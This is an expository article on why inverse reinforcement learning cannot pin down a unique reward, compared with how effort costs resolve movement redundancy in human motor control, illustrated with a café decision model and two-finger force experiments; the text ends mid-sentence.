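# Effort costs and reward ambiguity in inverse reinforcement learning

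## Background: limb redundancy, inferred rewards and problems with many solutions

Inverse reinforcement learning means inferring an agent's goals from its behaviour. An observer watches a person, an animal or a machine, assumes that its actions serve some purpose well, and works back to a numerical description of that purpose. But the same behaviour usually fits many purposes. If a woman walks from her flat to a café, she may want coffee, a warm room or the company of someone who works there, and an observer who records every step of the walk still cannot tell which.

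Researchers who study movement face a similar problem called redundancy, in which many movements or muscle commands achieve the same task equally well. A hand can reach a cup along countless paths, and for any one path the shoulder, elbow and wrist can divide the work in countless ways. Theories of motor control address this by assuming that the brain assigns a cost to effort. With the right sort of cost, only one of the movements that reach the cup minimizes it, and the theory predicts that movement.

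Both problems have too many answers, but in the limb problem, a cost on effort leaves only one. Could a cost term also leave the observer outside the café with a single answer?

### Well-posed problems and regularisers

Mathematicians have a standard for problems of this kind, which goes back to a 1902 paper by Jacques Hadamard. In its modern form, as the lecture notes *Introduction to Regularization and Learning Methods for Inverse Problems* (2025) state it, a problem is well-posed if it meets three conditions:

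- Existence: the problem has a solution for every possible set of data.
- Uniqueness: it has only one.
- Stability: the solution changes continuously with the data, so that a small enough error in the data does little harm.

A problem is ill-posed if it has no solution, has more than one, or has a solution that depends unstably on its data. Hadamard's 1902 definition of a well-posed problem required only existence and uniqueness, according to *Inverse Problems in Classical and Quantum Physics* (2009); his well-known example of instability came two decades later.

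Stability is the least obvious of the three, and the 2025 lecture notes illustrate it with differentiation. Suppose an engineer wants the rate of change of a recorded quantity, and the record contains an error of δ sin(2πkx), a ripple of height δ that repeats k times over the length of the record. The slope of that ripple reaches 2πkδ, so for a fixed δ the error in the rate grows without limit as k increases. With δ = 0.01 and k = 100, an error of 0.01 in the record becomes an error of 6.28 in the rate.

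The usual remedy is a regulariser, a term added to an objective to make its best solution unique or stable. Benning and Burger (2018), in *Modern Regularization Methods for Inverse Problems*, trace the practice to the mathematician Andrey Tikhonov, and describe the basic move as replacing the ill-posed problem with a family of well-posed ones that approximate it. In the simplest case the engineer wants a number u and has data f, where f = σu and σ measures how strongly u shows up in the data. Dividing f by σ is exact but dangerous when σ is small. Tikhonov's method instead looks for the u that minimises

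(σu − f)² + αu²,

where α is a small positive number. Setting the derivative to zero gives u = σf/(σ² + α).

For a ripple that repeats k times, integration multiplies the rate by σ = 1/(2πk), and differentiation has to undo this. With α = 0.001, a slow component that repeats once is multiplied by 6.04, close to the correct 6.28. The fast ripple is multiplied by 1.59 instead of the 628 from plain differentiation, so the error of 0.01 in the record now adds about 0.016 to the answer. This introduces a small bias in the slow component, which is usually worth accepting to reduce the error from the fast ripple.

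Now let σ be zero, so that the data do not depend on u. The formula still returns a unique answer, u = 0, whatever the true u was, and this answer comes from the penalty alone. The lecture notes *Regularization of Inverse Problems* (2020) describe the general practice of using extra information about the unknown to select one of several solutions that fit. Selection means picking one of these solutions by some rule. Identification is stronger, because it requires the data and true assumptions together to leave only one possible answer. A regulariser always selects an answer, but it identifies one only if the preference built into it matches a fact about the world.

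### A small model of an agent

The standard model of an agent that acts step by step is the Markov decision process. Rawat and Rust (2026) set out its parts in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, and a simplified version of the walk to the café illustrates all of them.

The *state* is the situation the agent is in, here either home or café. The *actions* she can take are to stay or walk. *Transition probabilities*, written p(s′|s,a), give the chance of each next state s′ after action a in state s. In this example, walking from home gets her to the café with probability 0.8, and rain sends her back home with probability 0.2. Walking from the café always takes her home, and staying always keeps her where she is.

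The *reward function* r(s,a) gives the immediate reward for each action in each state. In this example, any walk has a reward of −1, staying at home 0, and staying at the café 2. The *discount factor* γ, a number between 0 and 1, multiplies a reward once for every step of delay. With γ = 0.5, a reward of 2 one step from now is worth 1 now.

A *policy* π(a|s) gives the probability of each action in each state. Consider the policy of always walking when at home and always staying when at the café. Its *value function* V(s) is the total discounted payoff the agent expects from each state onward. At the café she collects 2 now and is then in the same position one step later, so V(café) = 2 + 0.5·V(café), which gives 4. From home,

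V(home) = −1 + 0.5·[0.8·4 + 0.2·V(home)],

which gives about 0.67. Never leaving home is worth 0, so the walk pays.

An optimal policy is one that no other policy beats in any state. Its value function satisfies Bellman's equation, named after the mathematician Richard Bellman:

V(s) = max over a of [ r(s,a) + γ Σ p(s′|s,a) V(s′) ],

where the sum runs over next states. For a finite model this equation has exactly one solution, and Rawat and Rust point out that, ties aside, a single action attains the maximum in each state. Going from a reward to the best behaviour is therefore a fairly tame problem, apart from the labour of computing it.

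### Inferring the reward

In reinforcement learning, a machine has a reward function and learns, by trial and error, a policy that earns high reward. Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, reversed this task and defined the new problem as extracting a reward function from observed, optimal behaviour. They suggested that engineers could use it to teach machines skills by demonstration, and scientists could use it to find out what a natural system is optimising. AIhub's *understanding the impact of misspecification in inverse reinforcement learning* (2023) formally states the problem as inferring a reward function R from a policy that the agent computed from R. Economists who study revealed preferences do something similar, but mostly with single choices, whereas inverse reinforcement learning deals with long sequences of choices.

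Inverse reinforcement learning works at scale. In what Rawat and Rust believe to be its largest published application, engineers fitted a route-preference function with 360 million parameters to 110 million Google Maps trips. They inferred how travellers trade distance against traffic, hills, safety and scenery, and recommendations based on these preferences improved a global measure of route quality by 16 to 24 per cent.

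Control engineers had already worked on this problem for decades under the name inverse optimal control. They infer a cost to minimise rather than a reward to maximise, and the cost is the negative of the reward. The roboticist Bagnell (2015), in *An Invitation to Imitation*, prefers the older term, which connects to work by Rudolf Kalman in 1964. He objects to "inverse reinforcement learning" because reinforcement learning treats the workings of the environment as unknown, whereas researchers who infer rewards typically take them as known. That distinction has since blurred, and the two names now cover the same problem. Wang, Ringh and Zhang (2026), in *Consistent inverse optimal control for infinite time-horizon discounted nonlinear systems*, pose inverse optimal control on a discounted Markov decision process, and Yu, Ni and Jiang (2026), in *Structure and Conditioning in Finite-Horizon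 Continuous-Time Inverse LQR with Unknown Dynamics*, infer the cost and the environment's dynamics together.

Inverse reinforcement learning always satisfies Hadamard's condition that a solution exists, because a reward of zero everywhere makes every policy optimal. Wang and colleagues need an explicit assumption to exclude this useless solution.

The café model shows that behaviour does not determine a unique reward. If everything is fixed except the payoff c for staying at the café, walking there from home is worth (0.8c − 1)/0.9, which is positive whenever c exceeds 1.25. A café worth 1.3 and a café worth 50 therefore produce exactly the same behaviour. In this example the cost of walking is known and only one number is in doubt; the full range of rewards that fit is much wider. Arora and Doshi (2018), in *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, call the task "essentially ill-posed",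 and *Is Inverse Reinforcement Learning Harder than Standard Reinforcement Learning?* (2023) describes its solution as "inherently non-unique" for every problem of the kind.

*Inverse Concave-Utility Reinforcement Learning is Inverse Game Theory* (2024) describes recent work that avoids this ambiguity by seeking the whole set of rewards compatible with the behaviour. These are the rewards under which no departure from the observed policy, in any state, would have done better. In the café model the answer would be "1.25 or more", and that answer is unique. However, an engineer who must give a robot one particular reward still has to choose from the set.

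Even when theory guarantees a unique cost, estimates from real measurements can be too unstable to recover it. Yu and colleagues study agents with linear dynamics that minimise a weighted sum of squared deviations from a target and squared commands. They prove that the weights are recoverable under certain conditions, once a convention has fixed their overall scale. Their proof comes with three indices, one of which measures how strongly a change in the weights would make the behaviour depart from optimal. As any of the indices approaches zero, the guaranteed accuracy deteriorates rapidly. Noise causes a further problem. Wang and colleagues cite a result that a common method, which looks for the cost whose optimality conditions the data violate least, gives inconsistent estimates on noisy data, so collecting more observations does not remove the error.

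### Effort as the brain's regulariser

In their review *Cognitive control as a multivariate optimization problem*, Ritz, Leng and Shenhav (2021) borrow from motor control, where they distinguish three sources of redundancy. The hand can take many paths to the same cup. The arm has more joints than most tasks need, so different postures can produce the same hand path. Muscles come in opposing pairs, so more pull on one side can cancel more pull on the other. Citing Hadamard, Ritz and colleagues call the planning problem ill-posed because it has more than one solution. They argue that it may also be unstable, because a small change in a goal, passed back through this redundancy, can produce a very different plan.

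Ritz and colleagues' remedy follows motor theorists of around 1990, who proposed that effort costs act as a regulariser. Among all the plans that achieve the same outcome, only one takes the least effort. Ritz and colleagues find this idea attractive partly because effort costs do not simply track the energy the body uses. Metabolic demand should rise in proportion to muscle force, but a cost that rises with the square of the force explains people's movements better, and how effortful a task feels has little to do with signals from the body. They suggest that effort costs may exist partly because they make planning possible.

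Ritz and colleagues then apply the argument to thought. Cognitive control is the ability to direct one's own attention and responses towards a goal, as when someone names the ink colour of a printed word and ignores the word itself. In a common model of such decisions, noisy evidence builds up until it reaches a threshold. A person can respond well by gathering evidence faster or by adjusting the threshold, and different combinations earn the same reward per minute. A cost on fast evidence-gathering would remove this redundancy by leaving a single best combination. Since people give up money and even accept pain to avoid demanding mental tasks, Ritz and colleagues think it "plausible" that mental effort regularises mental planning. As a precedent in the study of vision, Poggio and Torre's *Ill-posed problems and regularization analysis in early vision* (1984) treated the recovery of solid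 shape from patterns of light as an ill-posed problem and applied regularisation to it.

The evidence on mental effort is suggestive at best. In one experiment that Ritz and colleagues describe, larger rewards for correct answers led people to gather evidence faster and lower their thresholds, while larger penalties for errors led them to raise their thresholds, as a model of reward per unit time predicts. This is good evidence that people set several controls jointly, but it does not show that effort is costly *because* a cost makes the choice unique. The review also lists rival explanations, including that effort costs favour habits that transfer between tasks.

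Ritz and colleagues use an effort cost as a regulariser for an agent who has a goal and needs a plan. They do not propose it as a way for an observer to infer what someone wants. They mention the observer's problem once, noting that researchers who fit the evidence model to behaviour cannot recover all its parameters and have to fix at least one in advance. That resolves the ambiguity by convention and does not involve effort.

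### Two directions called "inverse"

Motor control and inverse reinforcement learning both use the term "inverse problem", which makes their problems look more alike than they are. In physics, a direct problem runs from cause to effect and an inverse problem runs from effect to cause. Muscle commands cause movements, so the inverse problem in motor control is to get from a goal to the commands that would achieve it. Inverse reinforcement learning treats the goal as the cause and the behaviour as the effect, so its inverse problem is to infer the goal from the behaviour. The inverse problem in motor control is therefore roughly the forward problem in inverse reinforcement learning.

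An effort cost in the agent's planning can guarantee that each goal leads to a single action. But an observer trying to infer the goal needs different goals to lead to different actions, which an effort cost doesn't guarantee. For example, the café model already includes an effort cost, the −1 for walking, yet the same policy is the unique best one for every café payoff above 1.25.

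## How an effort cost picks one movement out of many

The Soviet physiologist Nikolai Bernstein asked skilled blacksmiths to strike the same point repeatedly with a hammer. They hit it each time, but their arms moved differently on every stroke. According to Paclet and Duprat (2026), in *Degeneracy along the sensorimotor hierarchy*, this observation raised the problem of redundancy, one of the founding problems of motor control. Mulla and Keir (2023), in *Neuromuscular control*, count more than 70 muscles in the human upper limb and 34 independent ways its joints can rotate.

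Ritz and colleagues borrow the three redundancies, in hand paths, joint angles and opposing muscles, from Mitsuo Kawato's group in Japan. Kawato, Maeda and colleagues (1989) point out in *Trajectory Formation of Arm Movement by Cascade Neural Network Model* that infinitely many paths remain even if the task also fixes the duration of the reach and a point the hand must pass on the way. If two opposing muscles pull at equal distances from a joint, only the difference in tension turns it, so tensions of 4 and 0 turn the joint the same way as 7 and 3.

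The tensions of 7 and 3 also make the joint stiffer, which matters when someone bumps the arm. Paclet and Duprat stress that commands with the same effect in one situation can have different effects in another. The movement scientist Mark Latash goes further and calls the surplus "abundance", a resource rather than a problem. Even so, the arm has to move in one particular way.

Kawato and colleagues describe two ways to pick one movement out of many. One is to use a feedback controller, which keeps correcting the limb towards its target. It ends up with one posture and one set of commands, which depend on the starting posture and on how strongly the controller corrects. The other is to assign every movement a cost and choose the one with the lowest cost.

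### The classic movement costs

When people reach from one point to another, the hand follows a roughly straight path and its speed traces a bell-shaped curve. Tamar Flash and Neville Hogan proposed in 1985 that people move so as to minimise jerk, the rate at which acceleration changes. If X and Y are the coordinates of the hand and T is the duration of the reach, the cost is

½ ∫₀ᵀ [ (d³X/dt³)² + (d³Y/dt³)² ] dt.

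For a straight reach of length D that begins and ends at rest, with no acceleration at either end, calculus gives exactly one minimum:

X(t) = D(10s³ − 15s⁴ + 6s⁵), where s = t/T.

The speed peaks halfway, at 1.875 times its average. A reach of 30 cm in 0.65 seconds should therefore peak at about 0.87 metres per second.

Jerk depends only on how the hand travels, and not on the arm that carries it. Yoji Uno, Kawato and Ryoji Suzuki replaced it in 1987 with a cost on changes in torque, the turning force at each joint. If τᵢ is the torque from the i-th actuator, their cost is

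½ ∫₀ᵀ Σᵢ (dτᵢ/dt)² dt.

Minimum jerk and minimum torque change make the same predictions for reaches in front of the body but not elsewhere. For a reach that starts with the arm stretched out to the side, minimum jerk predicts a straight path and minimum torque change predicts a curved one. Uno's group tested 16 people, and all of them moved in a curve. Kawato and colleagues are most convinced by a comparison of two reaches with the same start and end, one through a point to the left of the direct line and the other through the mirror image of that point on the right. Minimum jerk predicts the same speed profile for both, because mirror-image paths have the same jerk. Minimum torque change predicts two speed peaks on one path and one on the other, which is what people produced.

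A third cost adds up squared motor commands, Σᵢ ∫ uᵢ² dt, where uᵢ is the command to muscle i. This is what researchers usually mean by effort.

Chris Harris and Daniel Wolpert proposed a fourth in 1998. On their account people minimise the variance of the hand's final position, and smoothness follows because larger commands carry more noise. Suppose that a command uₜ at moment t shifts the final position by wₜuₜ, and that its noise has a standard deviation of k·uₜ. If the noise at different moments is independent, the variance of the final position is

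k² Σₜ wₜ² uₜ².

This is again a sum of squared commands, with some moments weighted more heavily than others. O'Sullivan, Burdet and Diedrichsen (2009), in *Dissociating Variability and Effort as Determinants of Coordination*, conclude that optimizing for accuracy or for effort therefore leads to nearly the same movement when the only choice is how to spread commands over time.

Other costs are also hard to tell apart. Wong, Cluff and colleagues (2021), in *The energetic basis for smooth human arm movements*, simulated the 30 cm reach by minimising metabolic energy, squared torque change or squared muscle activation. The resulting speed curves correlated with the recorded human one at 0.99, 0.98 and 0.82. Because different costs can predict such similar movements, Berret, Chiovetto and colleagues (2011), in *Evidence for Composite Cost Functions in Arm Movement Planning*, infer the weights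 of several costs from recorded reaching instead of assuming one cost. The review *Embodied sensorimotor control* (2025) still lists finding a single cost that covers a large repertoire of movements among the field's challenges.

### Pressing with two fingers

A task without movement can show how a cost removes redundancy, and its mathematics is simpler than that of a moving arm. In this task, two fingers press separate buttons with forces f₁ and f₂ that must add up to 10 newtons (N), about the weight of a litre of water. Any split from 10 N and 0 N to 0 N and 10 N meets this requirement.

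Suppose that the cost is the sum of squared forces. Since f₂ = 10 − f₁,

f₁² + f₂² = 2(f₁ − 5)² + 50.

An even split of 5 and 5 has the lowest effort cost, 50. A split of 6 and 4 has a cost of 52, and using only one finger has a cost of 100.

Adding the squared forces treats a little finger the same as an index finger. Many researchers instead divide each force by the finger's maximum strength M before squaring, which gives (f₁/M₁)² + (f₂/M₂)². This sum is smallest when f₁/M₁² equals f₂/M₂², so the forces are proportional to the *squares* of the strengths. Among the people O'Sullivan and colleagues tested, maximum strength averaged 36.9 N for the right index finger and 17.7 N for the left little finger. If those two fingers must produce 10 N together, the sum is smallest when the index finger presses with 8.1 N and the little finger with 1.9 N.

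If the cost is instead the plain sum, f₁ + f₂, it equals 10 for every split, so minimizing it doesn't resolve the redundancy.

The sum of squares picks a single split because it is strictly convex, which means that the cost of the average of two different splits is always lower than the average of their costs. For example, the splits 3 and 7 and 7 and 3 each cost 58, while their average, 5 and 5, costs 50. If two different splits tied for the lowest cost, their average would also total 10 N and would cost less than either, which is a contradiction. This argument fails for the plain sum because the average costs the same as the original splits.

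The argument works only if the average of two solutions is also a solution. If a pillar stands on the straight line between a hand and a cup, the hand can pass it on the left or the right, but the average of those two paths runs through the pillar. The mirror-image paths have the same jerk, so minimum jerk cannot determine which one the hand takes, even though its formula squares the jerk. A cost also determines only the quantities that enter it. Minimum jerk can determine the hand's path but not the joint angles and muscle tensions that produce it, and Kawato and colleagues criticize it for this. They credit minimum torque change with determining all three at once.

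Strict convexity guarantees a unique answer but isn't necessary for one. If the cost is f₁/M₁ + f₂/M₂, without the squares, each newton from the stronger finger adds less to the total, so the optimum is to use that finger alone. Mulla and Keir state that, in general, linear costs put the optimum on the edge of the feasible set. People usually share loads between muscles and fingers instead, which is one reason researchers prefer squares or higher powers.

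Reducing effort or energy is the main aim in 73 per cent of papers that use optimisation to simulate movement, according to *A PRISMA systematic review through time on predictive musculoskeletal simulations* (2025). The most common measure is the sum of muscle activations, each raised to a power such as 2, 3 or 10. The choice of power also affects the predicted movement. High powers mainly penalise the hardest-working muscle. In one comparison in the review, low powers weighted by muscle volume produced a straighter-legged walk with harder impacts than high powers did.

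If each finger's f/M is raised to a power p, the best forces for the two fingers are proportional to M^(p/(p−1)). The table shows how the right index and left little finger would share 10 N under different costs, using the average strengths and noise levels from O'Sullivan and colleagues' experiment.

| Cost to minimise | Right index (N) | Left little (N) |
|---|---|---|
| Sum of squared forces | 5.0 | 5.0 |
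| Sum of squared forces, each divided by strength | 8.1 | 1.9 |
| The same with tenth powers | 6.9 | 3.1 |
| Variance of the total force | 7.9 | 2.1 |
| Sum of forces, each divided by strength | 10 | 0 |
| Plain sum of forces | any split | any split |

Each of these costs except the last gives a single answer, and together they give four clearly different answers. The mathematics gives no reason to think that any of them is the one the brain uses. *Lambda-Hold Control* (Lee, Lee and Ahn, 2026) criticises whole-limb models on the same grounds, because minimising effort in them yields a unique pattern of muscle activity that often correlates only weakly with electrical recordings from the muscles.

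### A small effort cost and a small miss

So far the fingers had to press with exactly 10 N. A softer version of the task penalises the miss and adds a small multiple α of the effort:

(f₁ + f₂ − 10)² + α(f₁² + f₂²).

This applies Tikhonov's method, from the problem of the noisy record, to forces. The best forces are equal, and setting the derivative to zero gives 10/(2 + α) for each finger. With α = 0.01, each finger presses with 4.975 N, for a total of 9.95 N. The agent undershoots by half a per cent because, near the target, the remaining accuracy is worth less than the effort it takes.

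When α is zero, every split that adds up to 10 is equally good, but any positive α makes the even split the only best one. As α shrinks towards zero, the undershoot vanishes and the split stays even, so a small effort cost can remove the redundancy with almost no harm to the task.

### What people do with two fingers

O'Sullivan and colleagues used this task in an experiment to separate accuracy from effort. Fingers differ in strength and steadiness, and the two are not perfectly correlated, so the costs make different predictions. Fifteen people pressed on two force sensors with the index or little finger of each hand, in all four combinations. They had to hold a total of 4, 8, 12 or 16 N for seven seconds, saw only the total on a screen, and earned more points the smaller their squared error. In separate trials, the researchers measured each finger's maximum strength and how much its force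 varied. The standard deviation of the force ranged from 0.82 per cent of its mean in the right index finger to 1.61 per cent in the left little finger.

Their model gives a weight ν to squared error, λ to squared force and μ to squared force relative to strength. Kolossiatis, Charalambous and Burdet (2016), in *How Variability and Effort Determine Coordination at Large Forces*, write it out in full. Let uᵢ be the command to finger i, kᵢ its noise level and g the target. If the two fingers' noise is independent, the expected squared error is

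(u₁ + u₂ − g)² + k₁²u₁² + k₂²u₂².

Noise therefore enters as one more cost on squared commands, and all such costs on finger i add up to a single coefficient,

aᵢ = νkᵢ² + λ + μ/Mᵢ².

The best plan makes a₁u₁ equal to a₂u₂, so finger 1 carries the share a₂/(a₁ + a₂). Multiplying all three weights by the same number does not change the forces, and the researchers fix the scale by convention.

Participants split the force far more evenly than they would have if they had cared only about their score, when the steadier finger would have produced much more of it. In the best-fitting model, plain squared force had the largest weight, and variability made up only about 13 per cent of the total cost, even though only accuracy earned points. All three terms improved the fit. The researchers calculated that sharing the force this way raised the standard deviation of the total force only 7.2 per cent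 above the lowest achievable value.

The model also predicts an undershoot of 0.065 per cent, which corresponds to an α of about 0.0013 in the simple formula with two equal fingers. The observed undershoot averaged 0 per cent with a standard deviation of 0.34, so it is compatible with the prediction but varied far too much to confirm it. The evidence for an effort cost here therefore comes almost entirely from the split between the fingers.

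Kolossiatis and colleagues repeated the experiment with 14 people and total forces of up to 28 N. At low forces they found the same pattern. From about 20 N upwards, force relative to strength counted as much as absolute force, and the stronger finger took on more of the load. Weights fitted at 8 N would therefore predict the wrong split at 24 N. The researchers conclude that people change their cost function with the force required, but the limited strength of the little finger may explain part of the shift. The study concentrated on the left little and right index fingers, and participants' little fingers could produce only 12.7 N on average, slightly less than the 13 N needed for an even split of 26 N.

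Emanuel Todorov and Michael Jordan explained in 2002 how an effort cost can have a single best solution even though Bernstein's blacksmiths never moved the same way twice. In their account, the cost selects a rule for correcting errors instead of one fixed movement. Corrections take effort, so the best rule corrects only the errors that harm the task and lets the others accumulate. O'Sullivan and colleagues found signs of such a rule. When only the total force mattered, the two fingers' forces varied in opposite directions, with a correlation of −0.28, so one finger's surplus tended to cancel the other's shortfall. When four further participants had to match a separate target with each finger, the correlation was 0.02.

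### Do people minimise effort?

There is fairly direct evidence against energy, the most natural candidate for the cost. In *The central nervous system does not minimize energy cost in arm movements*, Kistemaker, Wong and Gribble (2010) had people reach while holding the handle of a robot. The robot pushed on the hand so that the path needing least energy differed substantially from the usual one. Even after long exposure, people moved as they had without the pushing, using much more energy than they needed to. The researchers then had them practise the lower-energy path, but people returned to their old path when given a free choice.

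This result is stronger evidence against energy as the effort cost than against squared commands, which do not track energy. In O'Sullivan and colleagues' task, the energy needed to hold the forces rises with their plain sum, so every split of the same total takes the same energy. Energy therefore cannot explain why people prefer some splits to others.

But squared effort also has problems. De Rugy, Loeb and Carroll (2012), in *Muscle Coordination Is Habitual Rather than Optimal*, asked people to steer a cursor to 16 targets by pushing with the wrist. They recorded the electrical activity of five wrist muscles, used a computer model to convert it into force, and moved the cursor according to that force. They could therefore change a muscle's effect on the cursor without altering the muscle itself.

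In the first experiment, the researchers switched one muscle off in the model, so that using it was wasted effort. Someone minimising effort would gradually stop using it. Instead, the six participants nearly tripled its activity, which had not come down after 768 trials. They pushed harder and in different directions to reach the targets, but kept the same proportions of activity between muscles. Adding noise to one muscle did not make people avoid it either. The researchers then temporarily damaged a real muscle by stretching it while electrical pulses made it contract, so that the participants' senses could register the change. Activity in that muscle rose by 80 per cent, compared with the 17 per cent predicted by a model that minimised squared activity.

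De Rugy and colleagues tested whether people fail to use the better pattern because their nervous system cannot produce it, which would be a defence of effort minimisation. They had people turn the forearm one way while the model simulated the wrist turned the other way. The same people had already produced the pattern for the simulated posture when their arm was actually in it, but they still stayed closer to the pattern for their real posture. The researchers interpret this to mean that people learn and recall commands that are good enough, rather than computing the best ones afresh.

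Practice in these experiments lasted only one and a half to two hours. The authors acknowledge this but reply that people learned to hit the targets in that time. They also accept that effort and variability can explain the muscle patterns people normally use. The experiments are therefore strong evidence against quick re-optimisation, but much weaker evidence against the idea that years of practice have made ordinary habits economical. Either way, an observer who assumed that people's movements were already optimal for their current bodies would be badly misled, and might conclude that someone with a newly damaged muscle liked using it.

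Other replies defend the effort explanation by changing what counts as effort. Wong and colleagues argue that researchers had left out some of the energy that movement uses. They had ten people swing both arms back and forth at different rates, with shorter swings at faster rates so that mechanical power stayed the same. Raising the rate from 0.58 to 1.36 swings per second increased the energy people used above rest from 5.3 to 19.0 watts. They attribute the increase to switching muscle force on and off quickly, which requires the muscle to pump calcium. If so, smooth movements use less energy, and saving energy can explain the bell-shaped speed curve that others had attributed to accuracy. They concede that they cannot tell from their data which explanation is right. They also found that a standard muscle model overestimated the energy used in these movements by up to 6.2 times, which is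 a reason to be wary when a model is used to identify the path that takes the least effort. None of this explains why people whose arms were guided by the robot ignored an easier path they had practised.

Effort may also influence the choice of movement more when the movement takes more effort. *Load emphasizes muscle effort minimization during selection of arm movement direction* (2012) describes earlier tests in which people freely chose which way to move the arm, and their preferences did not support the idea that they minimise muscle effort. When a load was added, their preferences did support it. People may also minimise effort over groups of muscles they habitually use together, rather than over single muscles. In *Effort minimization and synergistic muscle recruitment for three-dimensional force generation* (2013), minimising effort over such groups predicted recorded muscle activity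 better than minimising it muscle by muscle.

These replies are reasonable, but each adds freedom to the theory, and with enough freedom in the choice of cost, almost any behaviour minimises some cost. De Rugy and colleagues therefore conclude that data used to infer a cost cannot also test whether the behaviour is optimal. Testing that requires changing the body or the task, and when they ran such tests, the predictions failed.

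### Simulated bodies without an effort cost

Researchers can use simulations to test whether a body with redundant muscles needs an effort cost, since they can leave the cost out. In *What Makes a Model Breathe?*, Selder, Kristensson and colleagues (2025) trained 60 policies for a simulated arm with 26 muscles. The arm had to press whichever of four coloured buttons matched a display. The reward combined a bonus for pressing the right button, a penalty on distance from it and a penalty on effort. The researchers varied the form and weight of each term.

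Every policy trained without the bonus failed, typically by touching the buttons from the side. Policies with the bonus but no distance penalty succeeded at most a quarter of the time. The effort penalty was optional, since policies trained with only the bonus and the distance penalty could press all the buttons and showed no clearly unreasonable movements. Adding an effort penalty with a suitable weight reduced irregular movement. When the weight was too large, the arm pressed only the nearest buttons or did not move at all, because acting was no longer worth the effort. The study covers one task and one model of the arm, so the right weight for other tasks or models is unknown.

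Lee and colleagues trained a skeleton driven by 90 muscles, rewarding it only for running forward fast without swaying sideways. It learned to sprint in a human-like way within about an hour. Part of the explanation is their controller, which sets the length at which a simulated stretch reflex begins to activate each muscle, rather than setting the muscle's activity directly. Because the skeleton stretches several muscles at once, the reflex activates them together. Sprinting also leaves fewer alternative movements than reaching for a cup, because most other ways of using the legs are slower.

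The learner did not need a unique best movement in either case. Training stops at some policy that earns enough reward, and if several do equally well, which one it reaches depends on the starting point and the random trials during training. A body can still act when several movements tie, but an effort cost makes the result more predictable and often more lifelike.

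## Why many rewards fit the same behaviour, and why the tie matters

A person reaching for a cup can make either of two equally good movements and still reach it. But when two reward functions fit an agent's behaviour equally well, an observer cannot simply pick either one, because she wants to know which one the agent has.

Many different rewards would make the agent's behaviour optimal, a problem Ng and Russell call degeneracy in *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. More data of the same kind will not resolve it. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch credit Russell with noticing in 1998 that the reward stays undetermined even when the observer has perfect information about optimal behaviour.

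The ties have several sources, some more harmful than others, and the café model can illustrate them all. In that model, walking has a reward of −1, staying at home 0, and staying at the café 2. A walk from home succeeds with probability 0.8, and the discount factor is 0.5. The best policy is to walk when at home and stay when at the café.

### Constants and units

An agent who gets the same reward for everything has no reason to prefer one policy to another. If every action gives a reward of 3, every policy is worth 3/(1 − 0.5) = 6, including walking to the café and staying there. The hypothesis that the woman is indifferent therefore fits whatever she does. Amin and Singh (2016) point out in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that watching her in other environments doesn't rule it out either. An indifferent agent might happen to behave exactly like one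 who cares, so a method guaranteed to recognise indifferent agents would have to misjudge some agents who do care.

Adding a constant to a reward that already varies is less serious. If the reward for every action rises by 1, the value of every policy rises by 2, so the ranking of policies stays the same. This holds only if the process never ends. If it ended when she reached the café, a large enough bonus per step would make it better for her to delay arriving.

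Rescaling is harmless in the same way. If every reward is multiplied by 10, a walk has a reward of −10 and a stay at the café has a reward of 20. Every policy is then worth ten times as much, so the best policies stay the same. Amin and Singh compare this to counting in cents instead of dollars. For rewards that depend only on the state, they prove that two reward functions lead to the same best policies in every possible environment exactly when they differ only by an added constant and a positive scale factor. They remove both differences by convention, setting the lowest reward to 0 and the highest to 1, so rewards of 1, 2, 3 and 4 become 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1.

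### Potential shaping

Other ties arise because an observer can move reward from one moment to another. Let Φ, the potential, be any function that assigns a number to each state. Potential shaping adds

γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

to the reward for every transition from a state s to a next state s′. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, proved that this leaves the best policy unchanged, whatever Φ is.

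The proof is short. Suppose that the agent passes through the states s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on. The discounted sum of everything that shaping has added is

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + …

The γΦ(s₁) in the first bracket cancels with the −γΦ(s₁) in the second, the γ²Φ(s₂) in the second cancels with the matching term in the third, and so on. After n steps, only γⁿΦ(sₙ) − Φ(s₀) is left. As n grows, γⁿΦ(sₙ) shrinks to zero, so the total is −Φ(s₀). This depends only on the starting state, which the policy doesn't affect, so every policy's value shifts by the same amount.

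In the café model, let Φ be 4 at the café and 0 at home. Shaping then adds 2 to the reward for each arrival at the café, subtracts 2 for each step spent there and subtracts 4 for each departure. The reward is now 0 for a step at the café and 1 for a successful walk there. The original reward describes a woman who likes being in the café. The shaped reward produces the same behaviour but describes a woman who likes arriving and gets nothing from being there.

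Shaping can also change the apparent cost of effort. After shaping, a walk from home gives a reward of 1 when it succeeds and −1 when rain sends her back, for an average of 0.6. In the original model, its reward was −1. Both models fit her behaviour, so we cannot even tell from it whether she finds walking a burden or a pleasure.

Ng and colleagues also proved that no other addition to the reward is safe in every environment. They studied this because engineers often give a learning machine extra rewards to guide it towards a goal, and some well-known failures came from bonuses that did not have this form. Suppose a trainer adds a bonus of 12 for each walk that reaches the café and subtracts nothing for leaving. Going home and coming back is now worth more than staying put (4.86 against 4), so the best policy is to walk back and forth for ever.

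### Outcomes, margins and unvisited places

If a reward can depend on how an action turns out, the agent's choices reflect only its average. The walk from home might have a reward of −1 in any weather, or 0 when it is dry and −5 when rain sends her back. If rain sends her back 20% of the time, the average is −1 in both cases, since 0.8 × 0 + 0.2 × (−5) = −1. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2023) calls a change that preserves this average S′-redistribution, where S′ is the next state.

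An observer also can't tell from the best action alone how much better it is than the alternatives. Setting out at once beats waiting a step by 0.33 when the café payoff is 2 and by 21.7 when it is 50, but the observer sees the same walk in both cases.

The agent's behaviour constrains rewards even less in places she never goes. Suppose there is a bar beyond the café, walking there from the café always succeeds, and each step spent there gives a reward of b. Going to the bar is worth −1 + 0.5 × 2b, and staying at the café is worth 4, so she would go if b were above 5. Since she never does, b could be any value up to 5, such as 4.9 or −1,000. If she couldn't reach the bar, b could be any value.

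A single recipe produces all the rewards that make the observed policy the only best one. Pick any number Ψ(s) for each state. Then pick a margin m(s,a) for each action, which must be zero for the action the agent takes and positive for every other. Now set

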